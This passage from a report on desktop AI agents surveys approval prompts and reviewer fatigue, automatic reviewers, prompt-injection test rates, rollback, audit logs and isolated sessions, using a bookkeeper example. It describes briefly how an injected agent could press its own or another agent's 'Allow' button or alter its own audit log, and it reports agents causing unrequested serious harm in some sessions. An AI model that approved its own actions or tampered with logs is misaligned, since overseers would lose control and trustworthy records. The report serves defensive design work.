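The usual remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. The following calculation is an illustration with invented attention rates. Suppose one prompt in a session contains a harmful action and is equally likely to come at any point. The person would catch it 80% of the time if it came first, and each additional prompt lowers that chance by a twentieth. With *n* prompts, the average chance of catching it is:

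```
0.8 × (1 − 0.95^n) / (0.05 × n)
```

The person misses the harmful action 65% of the time with 40 prompts and 24% of the time with three. The number of prompts would make no difference if attention didn't decline.

Reducing the number of prompts would help people like Anthropic's testers much less. If their detection rate fell in a straight line from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the fifty-first, they would miss the harmful action 88% of the time with 40 prompts and 83% with three. Fewer prompts help only if people read the ones that remain. Yan's results are also a reason for caution, since the group with ten prompts blocked no more than the group with 18. But those sessions took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for much fatigue to develop.

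The harmful action must also be among the three the person sees. Yan built a classifier that sorts agent tools by consequences such as spending or deleting. Even when the classifier sent uncertain cases to the user, about 11% of the tools that a rule should have stopped could pass without review. If a desktop tool missed consequential actions at that rate, the 24% in the illustration would rise to 32%.

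### Automatic reviewers and advance approval

An automatic reviewer is a model that checks each action and, if the action looks dangerous, blocks it or asks the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, a reviewer of this kind, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. The reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, and its performance didn't decline as the sessions went on. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

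Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. The two groups of users may have done different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode. But attacks on Claude without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this result shows little about how well the reviewer works. The comparison with Codex is more informative, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

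Independent evidence is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of auto mode on requests that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope ambiguous. The reviewer missed considerably more than the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real use, partly because it didn't check file edits. The bookkeeper's request would be similarly ambiguous if "send the overdue invoices" could mean this month's or every unpaid invoice since 2019.

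Another option is to approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently give plans more thought, though many of the rejections may express a preference for another approach and have nothing to do with danger. The bookkeeper could approve this plan:

```
open      Invoice 2041
change    due date to 15 January 2027
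save      the invoice
send      to accounts@northfield.example
ask       before anything else
```

The tool could then compare every action with the plan and ask only about differences. This gives the bookkeeper one thing to read instead of several, but it works only when the important values are known in advance. If the agent first has to find the customer's address, the bookkeeper still needs to check it before the email goes out.

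People find it harder to settle standing rules in advance. Participants in Yan's third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. SA-CUA avoids many such requests by checking uncertain values against trusted sources, but it fails some legitimate tasks as a result.

### Work while nobody is present

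A confirmation step only works if someone can answer it. Osaurus shows its approval cards in the chat window, and it ends the run immediately if an action needs approval while no chat window is open. This is inconvenient for overnight work, but it is safer than treating no response as approval. The macOS 27.3 option to ask every time creates the same obstacle to unattended work at the operating system level.

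Codex's locked use feature, which lets Codex work on a locked Mac, is off by default. When the user enables it, Codex installs a component that takes part in unlocking the Mac. Before each unlock, Codex checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted task, and each authorisation covers only one attempt. Other applications can't unlock the Mac this way.

These safeguards protect the computer from other people and programs, but they don't check the agent's own actions, such as whether it is sending the right invoice. OpenAI advises users to stay present for payment, account and security settings, and to avoid tasks that involve secrets unless they can approve each step. In *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers its browser agent, Google also advises against scheduling sensitive or critical tasks.

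The bookkeeper could let the agent draft invoices overnight. In the morning, the tool would reread each draft and ask before sending it. With thirty drafts, the bookkeeper would probably check the last few less carefully than the first, so it might help to group the routine ones and separately show any with a new address or an unusual amount.

### Whether an agent can approve its own request

An approval button is usually an ordinary button in an ordinary window. An agent with input rights could find "Allow" in the accessibility tree and press it, and a prompt injection could cause it to do so. The tool therefore has to prevent the agent from operating the tool's own approval dialogs.

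Codex's bans on operating itself, terminals and the Mac's permission prompts serve this purpose. Osaurus always asks before an agent uses Terminal, System Settings, Keychain Access, password managers or similar applications, even on its most permissive setting. Its documentation doesn't list Osaurus itself among these applications, but a user can exclude it with an application allowlist.

Such rules cover only the agent's own desktop tool. Two agents on the same Mac might each be unable to press their own buttons but able to press the other's. A script run from a terminal with the Accessibility permission could also press them. On Windows, the secure desktop protects administrator prompts from ordinary programs, but an agent's own dialog normally appears where those programs can reach it.

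A developer could make the dialog ignore native actions and synthetic clicks. But a person who uses voice control may also press the button through the accessibility interface, so this would lock out some disabled users. For a payment or a large batch of emails, the tool could instead require a fingerprint or a confirmation on the user's phone, where the agent has no input rights. The phone would also have to show the amount and the recipient, because otherwise the user would have to rely on the computer screen, which another program may have covered.

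## Rollback and isolated sessions

Rollback returns an application, a file or a whole machine to a recorded earlier state. Agents need it because people sometimes approve harmful actions when prompted, but rollback can't repair every mistake.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A change to the due date on an unsent invoice can meet all three conditions. Sending an email can't, because the bookkeeper has no access to the customer's mailbox and the customer may already have read the message.

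### Which native actions have an inverse

The accessibility interface is useful for rollback because a tool can use it to read an element's value and state before changing them. The table sorts common native actions by whether a tool could reverse them, based on what the interfaces offer rather than on tests.

| Native action | What to record first | Inverse | Where the inverse may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
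| Set a value | The old value | Set the old value again | The field has formatting that the tree doesn't report |
| Toggle a checkbox | The old state | Toggle until the old state returns | The program acts on the change at once, for example by sharing a folder |
| Select an item | The old selection | Select the old item | Selecting an email has marked it as read |
| Expand a menu | Whether it was open | Collapse it | Rarely |
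| Press a button | Depends on the button | None in general | Send, Pay and many others |

An action's name isn't enough to determine whether it can be undone. On the Mac, a tool can use the same press action for a checkbox and for the Send button, so it also has to check the element's role and name. Some buttons reverse each other, such as Next and Back. A developer could list these pairs for each program and treat every other button as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier similarly puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the most severe of its five classes.

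Even setting a single value can have side effects. If the agent changes the customer on an invoice, the accounting program may also load that customer's address, currency and tax rate. Changing back to the original customer may load that customer's default details instead of the ones the bookkeeper had entered by hand. To undo the change properly, the tool would have to compare the accessibility tree before and after the action and restore every field that differs.

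No published desktop tool appears to offer this kind of rollback for native actions, although HCU's change reports include some of the earlier values that rollback would need. The closest working system is TaskVM, a prototype that Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) present in *Task-State Governance*. It labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and undoes the reversible ones with an opposite gesture, such as unticking a box.

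However, TaskVM works from screenshots and acts only through simulated mouse and keyboard input. It removes accessibility labels from the information its models receive so that the agent uses only what a person could see on the screen. Its results therefore don't show how well rollback would work through native actions.

### The log that rollback depends on

A tool can't restore a value it never recorded. *CoAgent* (2026), which presents a system for coordinating agents, gives the example of a command that deletes a database. Nobody can reconstruct the contents afterwards, so the system copies them just before running the command. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. It argues that rollback is impossible unless the agent records the consequences of its actions as it acts.

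For the bookkeeper's due date, a useful log entry might look like this:

```
time       10:05:12
program    Ledger, invoice 2041
element    Edit "Due date"
action     set value
before     2026-12-31
after      2027-01-15 (confirmed)
undo       set value 2026-12-31, then press "Save"
only if    the field still shows 2027-01-15
```

The last line protects changes made later. If the bookkeeper has since moved the due date to 31 January, the tool should ask before overwriting that date.

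The entry for pressing Send would have no undo line, but it should still record the recipient, the attachment and the time. The bookkeeper would then know whom to contact and which version of the invoice that person received.

Tactile's logs, which Liu and colleagues built to explain failures, already hold much of this information. Tactile's policy also splits risky external actions into four phases: locating the control, drafting, verifying and submitting. If the agent stops before submitting, there is usually only a draft to discard.

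The log also needs protection from the agent. An agent with shell access could edit or delete its own entries, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists a tamper-evident audit log, one in which any alteration can be detected, among its principles for agents on Windows. Storing the log under an account that the agent can't write to would help prevent alterations.

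A log of old values also contains private data, such as customers' addresses and bank details. *CoAgent* deletes its captured data once an agent's work is final, and after that the work can't be undone. That may be too soon for an accounting error, since the bookkeeper might not discover a wrong due date until weeks later, when the customer doesn't pay on time.

### Undo, file versions, snapshots and corrections

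An application's Undo command is the narrowest form of rollback. It reverses recent edits in one document, takes no noticeable time and needs little storage. But the undo history often disappears when the user closes the document, and programs that keep records in a database may not offer Undo after a save.

Undo can reverse the user's work instead of the agent's. If the agent changes a date and the user then types a note in the same window, pressing Undo once may remove the note. Unsaved drafts can also be lost when a tab is closed. Waghmare and Sufi tested three browsers and found a case in which reopening a closed tab restored the text in a plain text box but not in a rich-text editor in the same browser.

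Many programs and cloud services keep earlier copies of a document that can be restored, and some file systems can take a snapshot of a whole disk volume. A snapshot usually takes seconds and uses little space at first, because the system only has to preserve data that later changes. A snapshot doesn't include records on a remote server. In a synchronised folder, the sync service may treat a restored file as the newest version and copy it to colleagues' computers, replacing their later changes.

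Restoring a whole file can also undo too much. If the accounting program keeps all its invoices in one company file, the bookkeeper could correct a due date by restoring the morning's copy, but would lose every payment entered since then.

Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with text files. Restoring the whole file brought back its original contents but erased later edits in both scenarios where someone else had changed the file after the agent. A three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, preserved later edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. When the edits overlapped, it left the conflict unresolved.

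The same problem arose with a small SQLite database. Deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but it also deleted a row that someone had later added to the table. A test that checked only whether the original state had returned would have passed.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. A snapshot of it can include the memory as well as the disk, so restoring the snapshot brings back open windows and unsaved text. The saved memory takes up the most space. A virtual machine with 8 GB of memory could need up to 8 GB for each full snapshot, so taking one before each of thirty invoices could use 240 GB, plus any changes to the disk. Taking one snapshot per session uses less space, but restoring it returns the machine to a much earlier point.

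Restoring a whole-machine snapshot undoes the user's changes along with the agent's. If the tool takes a snapshot at 10:00, the agent makes a mistake at 10:05 and the user notices at 11:30, restoring the snapshot discards everything the user did on the machine in those ninety minutes.

Restoring a machine can also cause mistakes. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't generally restore outside systems such as mailboxes and payment services. The accounting program might therefore show invoice 2041 as unsent even though the customer already has it, and the agent could send it again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to limit such repeats. The record has to be stored outside the machine, or restoring the machine will erase it.

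A compensating action counteracts an earlier action without erasing it. For example, if the agent sends an invoice with the wrong due date, the bookkeeper can send a corrected one. The idea has a long history in database research, where Garcia-Molina and Salem's "sagas" pair the steps of a long transaction with compensating steps.

Compensation can reach other people's systems, which snapshots can't, but it takes time and leaves traces. The customer now has two invoices and may pay the wrong one. After a leak, the bookkeeper can change an exposed password but can't take back a customer list that a stranger has copied.

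### What the research has tested

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out much of the thinking behind current work on undo for agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the proposed code beforehand. GoEx, their software for running an agent's actions, is therefore meant to let people undo what they don't like. For example, it could save a local copy of an email before deleting it, so that the email can be restored.

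For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose damage confinement, which means limiting the possible harm in advance. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. They also suggest letting users require atomicity, so that either every step of a task succeeds or the system returns to its starting state. The bookkeeper's task can't be fully atomic because it includes sending an email, which can't be undone. Sending the email last provides much of the benefit, since the agent can still restore the invoice if an earlier step fails.

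Later designs rely on the makers of tools and services to write undo code. In *CoAgent*, each tool is built with one part that captures the current state, one that performs the action and one that reverses it. The system marks external emails and payments as unrecoverable and delays them until the agents with priority have finished. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services return instructions for undoing each request, along with any deadline for doing so. The developer of an old accounting program probably won't add undo code to it.

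*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that a tool can always remove recent text from a model's context, but can reverse a change in the world only if the action has an inverse. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt so the agent can use it in the next one.

For agents that work through the screen, "rollback" often means returning to an earlier view. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that retraces its steps and then checks whether it has reached a valid state. *PrecogUI* (2026) uses buttons such as Back and Close to return, and warns that a saved screenshot is not a state the system can restore. Returning to an earlier view doesn't undo changes to data, so if an agent has changed the due date on an invoice, going back to the list of invoices doesn't restore the old date.

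TaskVM is the most relevant system with measured results. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 tests that required this. Two ordinary screenshot agents using the same model never did, one in 3 tests and the other in 5. However, they had no restore command, so the comparison mainly shows that agents need one. The sample is also very small.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks and took about nine minutes per task. The better of the two other agents met every requirement in 18 and took about four minutes per task. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, TaskVM failed only one, a rollback task in which a timing conflict with a signing window blocked recovery.

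Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise a recorded agent through TaskVM and through a chat window. Participants felt more able to correct the agent with TaskVM, rating recovery control 5.56 out of 7, compared with 4.63 for chat. Eleven used rollback in TaskVM and two used it in chat. But their own corrections were equally successful, with 18 of 35 succeeding in each interface. A visible rollback button may therefore increase people's confidence more than their success at correcting the agent.

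Waghmare and Sufi's work gives a rough idea of how many actions are reversible. They classified 536 tools that agents can call through MCP, 203 of which do more than read. Only 31 of those 203 (15%) were in the class where the previous state can be restored exactly, while 115 (57%) were in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders.

Even 15% may be too high. When Sufi reviewed a sample that contained all 31, only two of the 148 tools he rated ended up in the exact-restoration class. An AI system proposed most of his ratings, so this isn't an independent check. One reason for caution was that the documented way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control program, didn't fully restore the earlier state when a merge was in progress.

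Sorting actions by reversibility also did little to reduce prompts. In 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have triggered 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

None of these measured restorations took place in native desktop applications. TaskVM ran on a simulated suite of apps. It has an adapter for Linux desktops, but the paper doesn't report any tests of that adapter. Waghmare and Sufi used files, Git, databases and web forms. There seems to be no published test of rollback through the accessibility interface.

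### Keeping the agent's work separate

The most reliable way to handle an irreversible action is to block it until a person has checked it. For example, the agent can save the email to the customer as a draft, which the bookkeeper can then edit, delete or send. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* uses the same example and recommends withholding the ability to send email rather than relying on the agent to obey an instruction.

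Drafts take some of the bookkeeper's time and prevent the agent from finishing the job alone. They also don't work everywhere. OpenAI advises developers to treat typing sensitive data into a web form as transmitting it, even before anyone presses Submit, so a half-completed web form is less private than a draft in a local program.

A separate user account offers wider protection. It gives the agent its own desktop, files and settings, and file permissions can keep the agent out of the bookkeeper's folders. The agent's desktop tool generally can't read or operate windows in the bookkeeper's session either. If the agent also has its own login to the accounting program, the program may be able to block it from changing bank details, and the change history will show which edits the agent made.

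This arrangement removes much of the appeal of desktop control, because the agent can't use the bookkeeper's mail account, saved passwords or browser logins from the new account. Someone has to set up the agent's own access, perhaps with an extra software licence, and customers may receive invoices from an unfamiliar address. Copying all the bookkeeper's logins into the agent's account would avoid these problems but undo much of the separation.

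Microsoft has been building an agent workspace into Windows, a separate session in which each agent runs under its own account while the user continues to work. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), applications that the Copilot Actions feature opens also run under the agent's account, and the user can watch or take over.

By default, an agent in the workspace can use any application installed for all users of the computer. It can also ask for read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads. In later preview builds, the user can choose whether to always allow each agent this access, have it ask every time or never allow it. An agent with access to Documents can still damage the files there, so the user also needs backups or earlier versions of them.

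The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. Microsoft began gradually rolling it out to testers in November 2025. Nearly a year later, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (Shivam, 2026) still described agent accounts and workspaces as under development.

Microsoft Execution Containers restrict which files and network destinations an agent can use, and the agent can't change these limits. They could keep an agent from altering a company file or contacting an unknown server. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a forum copy of Microsoft's announcement, describes them as generally available. It doesn't describe rules for individual buttons, so a container that lets the agent reach the mail server wouldn't necessarily stop it from sending the wrong invoice.

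A virtual machine separates the agent even further from the user's computer. Restoring the agent's machine also doesn't erase the bookkeeper's work, which is on another one. OpenAI recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine for computer use whenever possible. The agent then needs its own copies of the applications and its own logins.

Companies can also rent such machines. Windows 365 for Agents provides Windows computers in Microsoft's cloud, which an agent uses for a task and then returns to a shared pool. Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026) reports that a person can take over to enter a password and that the audit logs distinguish the agent's activity from human activity.

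The service became generally available in 2026. In November, Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that lets agents on these machines use applications hosted on a company's own premises. This could let the bookkeeper's agent use an old accounting system without running on the bookkeeper's PC.

However, it would also connect the isolated machine to the company's real records. If the agent changed the wrong invoice there, restoring its cloud PC wouldn't change the invoice back. The agent could work on a copy of the company's data instead, and the bookkeeper could check the changes before applying them. If other employees had edited the real records in the meantime, someone would have to merge the two versions.
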